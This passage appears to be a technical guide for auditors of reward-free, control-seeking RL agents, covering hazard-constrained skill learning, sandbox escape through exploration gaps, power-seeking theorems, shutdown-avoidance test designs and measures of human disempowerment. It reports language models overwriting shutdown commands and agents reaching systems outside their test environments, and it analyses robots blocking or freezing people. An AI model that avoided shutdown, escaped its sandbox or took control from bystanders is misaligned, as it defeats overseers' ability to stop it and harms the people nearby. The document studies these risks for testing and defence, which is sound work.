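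In Hazard-Room, five simulated robots moved around a square room with four hazards. With two of them, a point and a racing car, the pattern was the same as in Nav2D. With the other three (a car, a robot dog and an ant), LSD failed to learn useful skills and hardly explored, so it rarely entered the hazards. An auditor who looked only at hazard entries would have given these failed agents a good score.

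Push-Room has a box in the middle, and the stated preference was to move it as far as possible. With every robot, HaSD's skills pushed the box over more of the floor than LSD's did. This shows that preferences can direct skills towards an object, but it isn't evidence that HaSD reduces harm, because the agent with the better score would also do more damage if the box held glassware.

HaSD relies on people to recognise the hazard in the clips they see and to compare enough of them. The settings allow for 1,280 comparisons in Nav2D and 2,800 for the more complex robots. With only 40 comparisons in Nav2D, HaSD was about as well aligned as LSD. In most of the experiments, a program with access to the hazard locations simulated the human choices. In a test with real choices, the authors made 1,400 comparisons in an hour and used them to build a simulated judge. The results were similar but noisier.

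The simulated judge in Nav2D added the distance from the start and subtracted 1 for each step in a hazard, so one extra unit of distance made up for one hazardous step. In Hazard-Room, the penalty was 100. An auditor who receives an agent trained on preferences should ask what trade-offs the judges were told to make.

One version of HaSD lets the user change α after training. Setting α to zero produces skills much like LSD's, which ignore the hazards. The researchers warn that a negative α can produce skills that go against human values, and they recommend keeping it positive. An auditor should treat α as an input, like z, and find out who can set it in deployment.

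### URSA and a cost constraint on a real robot

In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) used a method called URSA to train a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. The robot learned from 5 hours of real movement and, between real steps, practised in simulation using a model of its own dynamics. URSA searches for varied skills, but in the main experiment it also rewards forward speed, so it isn't strictly reward-free.

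The developers define a set of safe states by hand. In the main experiment, a state is safe if the robot's upright score is above 0.7. The cost of a step is 0.7 minus that score, and URSA tries to keep the expected discounted sum of costs at or below zero for every skill:

$$C(s,z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i c_{t+i}\,\middle|\,s_t=s\right]\le 0$$

The cost is negative when the robot is very upright, so time spent standing can cancel out a fall. If the score is 1 when the robot stands and 0 when it lies on the ground, these steps cost −0.3 and 0.7. With URSA's discount factor of 0.995, a robot that lies down for k steps and then stands forever has a total cost of (0.7 − 0.995ᵏ)/0.005, which is negative for any k up to 71. At 20 steps a second, the robot could lie on the ground for three and a half seconds and still satisfy the constraint. This cancellation was impossible in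 another experiment, on following speed commands, because the cost could not fall below zero.

The reported results don't show how well the safety constraint worked. URSA used about four times as wide a range of average joint angles as the two baselines, and it outperformed them in 5 of 9 simulated damage tests and 3 of 5 real ones. But neither baseline was URSA without the constraint, and Grillotti and colleagues don't report how often the robot fell. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which trains agents on tasks, does report falls, with 21 to 255 times fewer during training than a standard algorithm.

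The constraint also covers only posture, so a robot that leaves its training area upright is "safe" by the formula. When the robot did walk out of the area, a person had to return it. If the area had been next to a staircase, the developers would have needed to add another term to the cost or put up a fence.

Filling such gaps by testing on real robots is slow. URSA changes skills every 250 steps, or 12.5 seconds, so 5 hours allows 1,440 skill runs. Even if all the runs were independent and none showed a hazard, the 95% upper confidence limit on the hazard rate would be about 0.2% per run.

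### Why a constrained agent still needs testing

| Remedy | What somebody must specify first | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| DoDont | Videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour | Hazards missing from the videos, and narrow hazards on a shortcut |
| HaSD | Enough comparisons by people who can see the hazard | Rare hazards, and every permitted value of α |
| URSA | A formula for safe states | Brief violations, and hazards outside the formula |

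All three remedies change how the network is trained, and none guarantees that it will stay out of the hazard set once training ends. Methods designed to satisfy constraints can fail too. In the Safety Gymnasium experiments of *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, two of the comparison methods, PCPO and IPO, earned higher rewards but didn't find a policy within the cost limit.

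Grillotti and colleagues suggest learning the safety boundary from data instead of writing it by hand. But in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) point out that this requires examples of the agent breaking the constraint as well as examples of success. They use unsupervised skill discovery to produce some of those examples, since varied skills include unsafe ones. An auditor could do the same in a simulator and give the developer a labelled set of failures, while withholding some hazards for the final test.

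COLLIE reduces the labelling work by extending each human label of "good", "neutral" or "bad" to nearby states on its learned map. It builds the map on the assumption that consecutive states are usually about equally desirable. That holds for most of a rollout but can fail when a vase breaks or a robot goes over the edge of a stair, so the auditor should check the predicted labels just before and after such events.

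If a separate safety layer blocks unsafe actions, the auditor should test the agent with the layer on and, in the simulator, with it off. The first test measures the complete system, and the second shows how much its safety depends on the layer. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) reports a test of the second kind on agents trained to reach goals. After the researchers stopped enforcing a danger zone, agents trained with almost all versions of the method still reached the goal and avoided the zone. The paper doesn't present this result as a formal safety guarantee.

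### Exploration also tests the boundary

Game developers have used reward-free exploration to find flaws in an environment. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) trained 320 agents on a game map measuring 500 by 500 metres and 50 metres high. The agents earned a reward of up to 0.5 for reaching a point more than 5 metres from any place already visited. The reward for each point fell to zero as its visit count approached 500, so training continued to favour less familiar places.

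Episodes lasted one minute of game time. Later episodes started at places the agents had already visited, with priority for the least visited. After about 24 hours, the agents had covered 90% of the estimated 25,000 reachable points. Agents acting at random reached only areas that were easy to reach.

The researchers drew a boundary around the map and saved the path whenever an agent crossed it at a substantially new point. The agents left through a section of wall where the researchers had deliberately removed the collision barrier. They also found unplanned exits. In one place, an agent got stuck between two objects and the physics engine threw it into the sky and out of the map. The agents also entered one of two regions that were supposed to be unreachable.

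Gordillo and colleagues' agents treated a gap in a wall as another place they hadn't visited; they weren't trying to escape in any human sense. By exploring every corner, they exposed mistakes that the designers had missed. The same can happen in an audit, so the auditor should log boundary crossings as hazards and send some agents to explore the sandbox before trusting it. The auditor should also count repeated crossings at the same point, which Gordillo and colleagues did not, because the frequency matters.

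OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that language-model agents reached real systems outside the intended test environment in several 2026 evaluations. Those agents weren't trained on reward-free control objectives, so the incidents are evidence about the strength of sandboxes, not about the effects of those objectives.

### What the sandbox leaves out

A simulator contains only the interactions that somebody programmed. It usually omits side channels, which are unintended ways for the agent to affect or sense things. For example, a robot's vibrations might shake a shelf in the next room, or a program might fill a shared disk and stop another program from working. Simulators also tend to leave out people or give them fixed scripts. A real person might prop open a door that was locked in every test, or walk up behind a robot that is reversing.

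An agent rewarded for control can learn to exploit gaps in its sandbox, because they let it reach more states. Suppose the sandbox is the 4 × 4 room from earlier, and a gap in its wall leads to another 16 cells. If the agent can reach all 32 cells within the time horizon, its empowerment is 5 bits instead of 4. Training would then favour states from which the agent can use the gap, although nobody rewarded it specifically for leaving. Skill discovery has a similar effect, since a skill that ends outside the room is easy to tell apart from the others.

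The risk is greatest while the agent is still learning, including when the auditor fine-tunes a copy. A frozen policy doesn't learn from new gaps in the boundary, but it may already have learned a general habit of opening things. The auditor should therefore put the boundary's controls where the agent can't act on them, such as on a separate machine or behind a physical power switch. The auditor should also log failed attempts to cross the boundary as well as successful ones, because an agent that repeatedly pushes on a locked door in the sandbox may encounter an unlocked one after deployment.

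## Testing for resource acquisition and self-preservation

An auditor should expect an agent trained for control to collect resources and avoid shutdown, and can test for both. Resources include keys, tools, charged batteries and administrator passwords, which let the agent do things it otherwise couldn't.

A robot rewarded for empowerment gains from a spare battery as soon as the battery widens the range of places it could go, even if it never goes there, whereas a robot rewarded for delivering parcels gains only if the battery leads to more deliveries. Shutdown ends the first robot's reward because it leaves only one possible future, which is log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment.

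### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

Most of the theory concerns agents like the delivery robot. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, across the rewards it might have:

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s)-R(s)\big]$$

V* is the total discounted reward under the best policy for the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s.

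Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1. An agent that can move freely among n states and stay in any of them will settle in the one with the highest reward, which averages n/(n + 1).

| States the agent can choose from | Turner and colleagues' power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shutdown) | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 15 | 0.94 | 3.9 bits |

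Shutdown has a power of 0.5 because it might happen to carry a high reward. Its empowerment is zero whatever the reward.

The theorems count how often each action is optimal when rewards are swapped between states, so they don't depend on uniform rewards. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with two states, and the three states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. If γ is above ½, entering the room is best in four of the six possible orders, and shutting down is best only in the two that give it the reward of 3. In general, if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal under at least as many of these rearrangements. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes the condition that the agent can't reach either set of states in any other way.

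Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, including in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) restates these results and extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

### Power as the reward itself

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that an agent can also seek power for its own sake. It compares two regions that yield the same short-term reward, one where the agent has many possible actions and one where it has few. An agent that cares only about that reward may be indifferent between them, but an empowerment-seeking agent prefers the region with more actions.

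Their formal argument concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment and plans perfectly, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns by predicting its own actions. They rewrite one of Self-AIXI's terms so that

$$\text{variational empowerment}=\text{empowerment}-\text{gap between the agent's policy and the optimal one}$$

As the agent learns, the gap closes and the left-hand side rises. Closing the gap makes the estimate more accurate, but it doesn't show that the agent moves to states with higher empowerment, so the derivation supports less than the paper's title claims. The paper has no experiments, and its assumptions include unlimited computing power.

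An auditor of SEE's control-seeking policy doesn't need this derivation, because the developers made estimated empowerment the reward. The open questions are how well the trained network learned to pursue that reward and how far it will go to get it.

### Which objections still apply

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it at any price. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He raises five problems with using the theorems to argue that AI will permanently disempower humanity:

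- The theorems establish weaker claims, such as a tendency to keep options open.
- They treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough to fit a basic reinforcement learning model.
- They assume almost nothing about the designers, who choose the actual reward.
- Some of the threats have easy fixes.
- The agents lack moral understanding or motivation.

Several of these objections are weaker when control is the training objective. The designers chose a reward for having options, so nobody has to argue from rearranged rewards. The agents really are reinforcement learners with a reward attached to each state. A pure control objective includes nothing about morality, although a developer might apply it to a system with other training. An audit can also fail an agent for much less than disempowering humanity, such as taking every battery in the building.

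It remains unclear how much control such an agent would seek. Doubling the number of distinguishable outcomes adds one bit, whether from 2 to 4 or from 1,000 to 2,000, so each further bit takes more work. Thorstad also distinguishes what training rewards from what the network learns to optimise. An agent trained for control may have learned only a few habits that gave it control during training.

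His example of an easy fix replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By Turner and colleagues' counting argument, most rewards would then favour entering Dreamland. The objection that a sensible agent would treat all the harmless states alike would also undermine the counting argument about shutdown. An empowerment-seeking agent values having distinguishable states to choose from, even if all are harmless. If its classifier can tell 16 of them apart and the agent can choose among them, Dreamland gives it 4 bits of empowerment.

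*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the theory. It describes each situation by the lotteries available to the agent, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one situation offers all the lotteries of another and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the situation that offers it, and will accept a small enough risk to get there. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent could usually get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing.

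Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. His example has four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to ½ and leaves the others at ⅙ each. An agent that is happy with any outcome except one should choose A, which is certain to avoid the bad outcome, while an agent that wants only one outcome should choose B, which gives it a ½ chance of getting that outcome instead of ⅓.

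This limit doesn't apply to an exact empowerment maximiser, because its goal is known. Option A is worth log₂ 4 − log₂ 3 = 0.42 bits and option B is worth 0.21 bits, so the maximiser chooses A. Tarsney also notes that an agent might be intrinsically averse to power, which would be as likely as an attraction to it if we knew nothing about the agent. Training an agent for control gives us a reason to expect the attraction.

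The agent's effect on the rest of its environment depends on which variables are in the score. Thorstad discusses a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent allocates resources among regions of the universe. If the agent places no value on what happens in a region, it strips that region of resources whenever they would help elsewhere. Thorstad replies that the designers could give a high weight to the region where people live. A control objective has no such weight, only a list of variables that the agent is rewarded for controlling. Adding people's surroundings to that list would reward the agent for controlling them, while leaving them out would give it no reason to spare them.

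### The Crafter experiment

Ji and colleagues tested SEE in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights enemies. Their fast version has 17 actions and uses 1,345 numbers to describe what the player can observe. The classifier received only the 12 inventory numbers. The researchers left out health, hunger and thirst because otherwise a skill that lowered the agent's health would have counted as control.

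Each rollout began with 100 steps of the control-seeking policy, followed by up to 900 steps of one skill. Ji and colleagues trained five seeds and tested each in 128 random worlds. After a billion training steps, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per rollout without being rewarded for them. The best earlier agent trained on intrinsic rewards unlocked about 5.5 after the same number of training steps.

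That comparison leaves out some of SEE's training. To train the classifier, the researchers copied states from the rollouts and ran extra skills from them. This added 0.9 simulated steps for each counted step, so a billion counted steps took about 1.9 billion simulated steps.

The number of achievements also doesn't measure empowerment. When Ji and colleagues left out the normalising term throughout training, the agents unlocked more than nine achievements, but the score no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. Agents trained with the term from the start unlocked far fewer. In the main version, the term had only 40% of its final weight at a billion steps.

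In one published rollout, the control-seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led the agent to sleep and wake up, make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace and defeat an enemy. Ji and colleagues describe this as gathering empowerment and then spending it.

The researchers also report that early in training, agents built a "house" of plants and crafting tables for defence when enemies appeared. Agents also dodged and killed zombies and skeletons, which the researchers attribute to the fact that an agent loses all control when it dies. An agent rewarded with 1 for every step it stayed alive learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting. The paper gives no numbers for this comparison, so it's hard to judge how large the difference was.

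Each behavioural example comes from a single seed. Selected images from the other four seeds show that those agents also placed tiles, but the paper doesn't report how many rollouts contained a house or how long the agents survived.

The evidence for resource gathering is the strongest, since the achievement counts cover all five seeds. Resource gathering is also the least surprising result, because the score measured control over the inventory. The agent may have built the house for protection, but placing a plant or a table also changes the inventory, so the score can reward placing things even if they offer no protection. To separate the two explanations, an auditor could remove the enemies and see whether the agent still builds.

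### Matched pairs for resources

More generally, the auditor can run the agent in two environments that differ in one respect, such as whether a resource is useful, and compare its behavior. The designs below are proposals, so an auditor should first try them on small agents with known training objectives.

On the locked-store map from earlier, a key opens a two-cell store. The matched version has the same key in the same place, but a visible wall seals the store. The measure is the share of rollouts in which the agent takes the key on the original map, minus the share on the matched map. If the two shares are equal, the agent probably isn't taking the key to gain the store's extra cells.

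The auditor should work out in advance which choice the objective favours, because the answer can be surprising. Suppose the score covers only position and the horizon is eight steps. The agent needs nine steps from its starting cell to fetch the key and enter the store, so it can reach only the 16 cells of the room. Once it has taken the key, it can reach all 18 cells in eight steps, so its empowerment rises from 4.00 to 4.17 bits. With a horizon of ten steps, it can already reach all 18 cells from the start, so taking the key doesn't increase its empowerment.

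Now suppose the horizon is ten steps, the score also covers whether the agent holds the key, and the agent can't put the key down. Before taking the key, the agent could end in any of 15 cells without it or 18 cells with it, which makes 33 outcomes, or 5.04 bits. After taking it, only the 18 outcomes with the key remain. An empowerment-seeking agent would therefore wait near the key without picking it up, and an auditor who expected it to take the key could wrongly conclude that it had no drive for control.

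Even with the eight-step horizon, estimation errors could hide a gain of 0.17 bits. A better test would use a larger store, with most of it reachable within the horizon only if the agent already has the key.

Surplus resources need a different measure. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, a battery lasts 500, and the room contains ten batteries. The agent needs only two, so the auditor counts how many it takes beyond two, then subtracts the same count for dead batteries that look identical to the working ones. Including the inventory in the score can cause hoarding. If the agent can put batteries down, holding two lets it finish with zero, one or two, and holding a third makes a fourth outcome possible. The third battery adds log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits to the score, although the agent doesn't need it. Even a tenth battery adds 0.14 bits.

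### An interruption that the agent can avoid

Researchers already run shutdown tests on language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which models were told to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. They might have done this because shutting down would have kept them from finishing the problems. That explanation doesn't apply to a reward-free agent, which has no task to finish.

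For a robot, the auditor can turn on a warning light and stop the run a few steps later unless the robot presses a switch. Pressing it should cost something. Suppose the robot is in the middle of a room worth 4 bits per step, the switch is c steps away along a narrow passage worth 2 bits per step, and the stop comes after c steps. Treating those values as constant until the stop, the control objective favours going to the switch if

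$$2(1-\gamma^{c})+4\gamma^{c}\;>\;4(1-\gamma^{c})$$

This simplifies to γᶜ > ⅓. With γ = 0.95, reaching the switch is worthwhile if it is at most 21 steps away. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 109 steps.

The measure is the share of rollouts in which the robot presses the switch, minus the share when the same light comes on but no stop follows. The auditor repeats this at several distances. It's also worth including an idle mode based on Dreamland, in which the robot can't move but can choose among 16 patterns on a screen. If the score covers the screen, this mode is worth the same 4 bits as the middle of the room. Suppose the results for an agent with γ = 0.95 look like this, with 200 rollouts for each entry:

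| What follows the warning | Presses with the switch 10 steps away | Presses with the switch 40 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent stop | 180 | 24 |
| Nothing | 30 | 22 |
| Idle mode with 16 patterns | 34 | 20 |

At 10 steps, the difference between a permanent stop and no stop is 90% − 15% = 75 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 68 to 82. At 40 steps, the difference is 1 point, which could easily be due to chance. The robot avoids the stop when the switch is close enough to be worth the trip, and hardly ever avoids the idle mode. These results would be good evidence that the robot avoids losing control.

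The agent needs a way to know what follows each warning light. A frozen policy that never encountered the lights in training can't connect them to a stop, so its failure to avoid the stop would be uninformative. The auditor can instead use signals the agent encountered in training, or fine-tune a copy on the original objective with the warnings added. A result from the copy would show what the objective encourages, but the delivered agent may behave differently.

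The auditor should also check how the training code handled the end of a run. Some code counts the future reward after a stop as zero, which gives the agent a reason to avoid being stopped. Other code treats the stop as a time limit and estimates the reward that would have followed, which largely removes that reason. But if the estimated empowerment in a state is negative, as it can be with a poor classifier, a stop that counts as zero is better for the agent than continuing.

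### Telling control from novelty and habit

Any agent that earns a positive reward at every step has a reason to avoid shutdown, whether the reward is for control, novelty, movement or parcels. Interruption tests alone therefore can't show that an agent seeks control. They need companion tests in which seeking control and seeking novelty lead to different choices.

A screen that shows one of 16 patterns at random has 4 bits of entropy, but it offers no control because the agent can't influence it. A panel with four buttons, each always producing its own familiar pattern, is predictable but offers 2 bits of control. An agent trained for control should go to the panel if its score covers both, while an agent rewarded for prediction errors should go to the screen.

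| Change to the room | Drive for control | Drive for novelty | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal the store that the key opens | Takes the key less often | May inspect the new wall | Takes the key as before |
| Move the key to another familiar place | Fetches it from there | Little interest | Goes to the old place |
| Add the random screen | Ignores it | Approaches it | Continues its usual route |
| Add the four-button panel | Approaches it | Loses interest once it is familiar | Continues its usual route |

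The predictions for novelty assume that the agent can tell what it has seen before. A frozen policy without memory can't, even if its developers trained it on a novelty bonus. It may keep returning out of habit to places that were new during training. To test whether an agent still seeks novelty, the auditor needs an agent with memory or a copy that is still learning.

An agent can also have several of these tendencies at once. If it takes the key in 80% of rollouts when the store is accessible and in 30% when it isn't, access to the store accounts for about 50 percentage points, and novelty or habit may explain the rest. The full 80% still matters for deployment, because a missing key causes the same trouble whatever the agent's reason for taking it.

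### High empowerment as a sign of safety

Some researchers treat high empowerment as a sign of safety. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, call a state intrinsically safe when the agent's actions can lead to many different future states, because the agent can then prevent undesirable ones. By that definition, a robot in an open space is safer than one wedged in a corner.

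They tested the idea with a ball-shaped agent of radius 1 in a 20 × 20 box. A thick wall divided the box in two, with a goal on the far side and two tunnels through the wall. The tunnel in the middle was closer to the goal but narrower. The agent could move at most half a unit in each direction per step, so from the middle of a 10-unit tunnel it couldn't get out within the five steps over which the researchers measured empowerment. Its reward was

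$$R=\mathbf{1}_{\text{goal}}+\beta\,\mathcal{E}(s)$$

where the first term is 1 for reaching the goal and β sets the weight of empowerment. As β increased, the agent showed a stronger preference for the wider tunnel, although that route took longer.

The walls of the narrow tunnel caused no damage, and an agent that hit one moved back to the wall's surface. Zhao and colleagues report no accident rates, so the experiment shows that rewarding empowerment leads an agent to states with more empowerment, but not that the agent has fewer accidents.

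The reward also gives the agent a reason not to finish, because reaching the goal ends the run and stops the empowerment reward. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, staying forever in a state with a bonus of βE per step gives a discounted return of 20βE. This exceeds the return from going straight to the goal if βE is above about 0.05. Some of the extra time at high β might come from this incentive instead of caution.

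Ji and colleagues' later account of survival in Crafter also concerns the agent's own safety, because it treats death as the loss of all control. In their experiments, LatentGCE, a 2021 method from Zhao and others for estimating empowerment, correctly found the most empowered states of a simple pendulum and a ball in a box. But agents trained with it in AntSoccer kicked the ball into the corner of the arena, where empowerment should be low. A safety bonus based on a wrong estimate like this could lead a robot into the places it should avoid.

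Even when an empowerment estimate is accurate, a high-empowerment state may not be safe for people nearby. Zhao and colleagues also trained a pendulum on empowerment alone, and it learned to swing up from hanging and balance upright. A small push can send it either way from there, so its motor has the most influence. But if the motor fails, an upright pendulum falls and a hanging one stays where it is, so people standing near a heavy pendulum would be safer with it hanging, in the low-empowerment state.

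Shutdown has the same problem. By Zhao and colleagues' definition, a switched-off robot is in the least safe state possible because its actions no longer affect anything. But switching it off may be the safest outcome for a person whose hand is caught in its gripper. An auditor can still use a drop in empowerment as a warning that the robot is about to get stuck or fall, as long as they don't count commanded stops as failures and they log hazards to people separately.

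## Measuring loss of control for people and other agents

An agent can take options away from people without injuring anyone, for example by parking in a doorway or changing a shared password. A hazard set includes such cases only if the auditor thought of them in advance. The auditor can also look for them directly by computing how much control a person has with and without the agent running.

### The comparison

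Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define this loss for an AI assistant that serves one person, the user, in a space shared with somebody else, the bystander. They add up the bystander's empowerment over a run and compare two policies:

$$J_B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathcal{E}_B(S_t;\pi)\right],\qquad D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

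Here π_A is the trained assistant's policy, π_ref is a reference policy, and 𝓔_B is the bystander's effective empowerment over the next few steps. If D_B is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

To apply this method to a reward-free agent, the auditor replaces the assistant with that agent. The auditor needs the frozen policy, a simulator, a model of the person, a time limit and a definition of "inactive". The auditor then runs the simulation with the agent active and with it inactive, from the same starting states, and reports the difference for each person separately.

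Somebody who always takes the same route to the front door has an effective empowerment of zero, so blocking the route causes no loss of control by this measure. An auditor can avoid this problem by using potential empowerment or by counting the goals the person could reach.

### One corridor, two parties

Suppose a corridor has eight cells in a row and is too narrow for a robot and a person to pass each other. The person (P) stands in cell 1 and the robot (R) starts in its dock in cell 8.

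```
1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
P                    R
```

The robot's control objective covers its own position three steps ahead and treats the person as stationary. From the dock, the robot can reach 4 cells, which is 2 bits. From cell 5 it can reach 7 cells, or 2.81 bits, so the objective favours moving there.

The auditor gives the person six steps. With the robot in its dock, the person can reach cells 1 to 7, which is 2.81 bits. With the robot parked in cell 5, only cells 1 to 4 remain, or 2 bits. The robot has gained 0.81 bits and the person has lost 0.81 bits. (The two figures match because of this particular layout. In general they needn't.)

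The auditor should list the lost goals next to the score. If the front door opens off cell 7, the person can no longer leave the building, which matters far more than losing three stretches of floor.

The result also depends on how the robot reacts. Suppose it backs away one cell whenever the person comes next to it, and the person has to wait a step each time. Within six steps the person can now reach five cells, so the loss falls to 0.49 bits. Within nine steps the person can reach all seven, and the loss is zero. The auditor has to run the real policy against each of the person's possible action sequences, because the robot's position at one moment doesn't show how it will react.

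Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, describe control over a shared variable as a limited resource, so an agent with all of it leaves the other with none. Suppose a thermostat has eight settings and a robot picks a new one at random after every change a person makes. The person's control over the temperature drops from 3 bits to zero, but a test of which states remain reachable would not detect this, because all eight temperatures still occur. Yang and colleagues cite cases like this as their reason for measuring empowerment instead of reachability.

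### What "inactive" should mean

The measured loss in the corridor varies with the comparison.

| Compared with | Cells the person can reach in the comparison | Measured loss with the robot in cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot parked in its dock | 7 | 0.81 bits |
| The robot switched off where it stands | 4 | 0 bits |
| The corridor at the start of the run | 7 | 0.81 bits |
| A human porter who blocks cell 5 a quarter of the time | 7 or 4 | 0.61 bits on average |

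Researchers ran into this problem earlier when trying to train agents to avoid side effects. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be under a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that a poor baseline can reward interference, where the agent stops people from changing things, and offsetting, where it undoes its own useful work to get back to the baseline.

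Using the starting state as the baseline can reward a robot for interfering with other people. Suppose the robot never leaves its dock, and builders put a crate in cell 6. The person can now reach 5 cells instead of 7, so the comparison counts a loss of 0.49 bits against the robot, even though the robot didn't cause it. A robot that drove the builders away would get a perfect score because the person could still reach all 7 cells.

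A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. As the robot drives from its dock to cell 5, its penalties add up to 0.81 bits. After that, staying put is the same as doing nothing, so the total doesn't change whether the robot blocks the corridor for a minute or a day. Doing nothing can also be harmful. A car whose driver does nothing on a bend leaves the road, and comparing actions with that outcome would excuse a good deal of damage. The 2018 paper suggests "following the road" as a better default, but notes that such defaults are hard to define without referring to a task.

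Using the porter in the table as a comparison raises the same difficulty. A typical human operator is a sensible comparison for a delivery robot, but a reward-free agent has no job, so the auditor would have to choose a job for it first. If the decision is whether to put the robot in the building at all, the most relevant comparison is the docked or absent robot.

Attainable utility preservation takes a different approach, and measures changes in the agent's own abilities. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the penalty as a distance from a baseline action a₀, which amounts to

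$$\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

before scaling, where Q_i is the total reward the agent could expect under auxiliary reward i after taking the action. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, found that this led to cautious but effective behaviour even when they generated the auxiliary rewards at random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* reports that variants of the method compared favourably with one that preserves reachability in a range of gridworlds.

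The penalty could discourage the robot from moving to cell 5, because its own abilities change there. But if the robot can lift crates and the person can't, leaving a crate in cell 5 hardly affects the robot but keeps the person from reaching three cells. An auditor could compute the penalty from the person's Q-values instead of the robot's. It would then make sense to drop the absolute value, which would penalize the robot as much for opening a locked door for someone as for locking it.

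### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues tested their definition in Disempower-Grid, a set of 5 × 5 gridworlds with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The two simulated people follow the shortest path to their goals, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant capability, and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander.

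The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could easily be due to chance in the first two rows, but it's much too large for that in the last two. More capability didn't always make things worse, and the empowerment objective did best with the most capable assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant expected the bystander to move at random and so had little reason to freeze it, while the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise to suppress. They didn't test this explanation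 separately.

In rollouts from the layouts with the most disempowerment, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap out of them and stood in it. One that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing the bystander never helped the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

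The trapped bystander's measured loss of control depends on the reference policy. An assistant that did nothing would also have left the box in place, so the loss would be zero compared with inaction. Leaving it there counted as disempowerment because the reference assistant acted uniformly at random and would sometimes have moved the box. In the last row of the table, a random assistant would also sometimes freeze the bystander, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet.

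There are other reasons not to read 27–96% as an estimate of how often real assistants disempower people. Under the paper's definition, any drop in the bystander's empowerment counts as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant with small, essentially random effects could score around 50%. The layout generator also confines the user at the start and keeps boxes off the bystander's path, so the bystander has more empowerment to lose. In a separate set of 110 layouts with keys, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106.

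The published estimator is also narrower than the definition. It tries each of the bystander's first actions, then moves everyone at random until the third step and records where the bystander ends up. It captures the situations the assistant creates, but not how the assistant would respond to the bystander from there. In the corridor, it would give the same score to a robot that backs away and one that stays put, as long as both were in cell 5. An auditor should have the assistant follow its own policy instead of moving at random.

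These assistants were working for somebody else, but the paper's theorem also applies to an agent that seeks control for itself. It concerns actions that raise one party's empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ. If the trained policy chooses such actions more often than the reference policy does, by a discounted total of η, and the bystander's gains from everything else are at most ε, the bystander loses at least ηδ − ε. With η = 5, δ = 0.3 bits and ε = 1 bit, the loss is at least 0.5 bits. The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, since ε has to cover every other difference between the two policies. But it suggests checking the logs for repeated actions that help the agent at someone else's expense.

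### Making human control the objective

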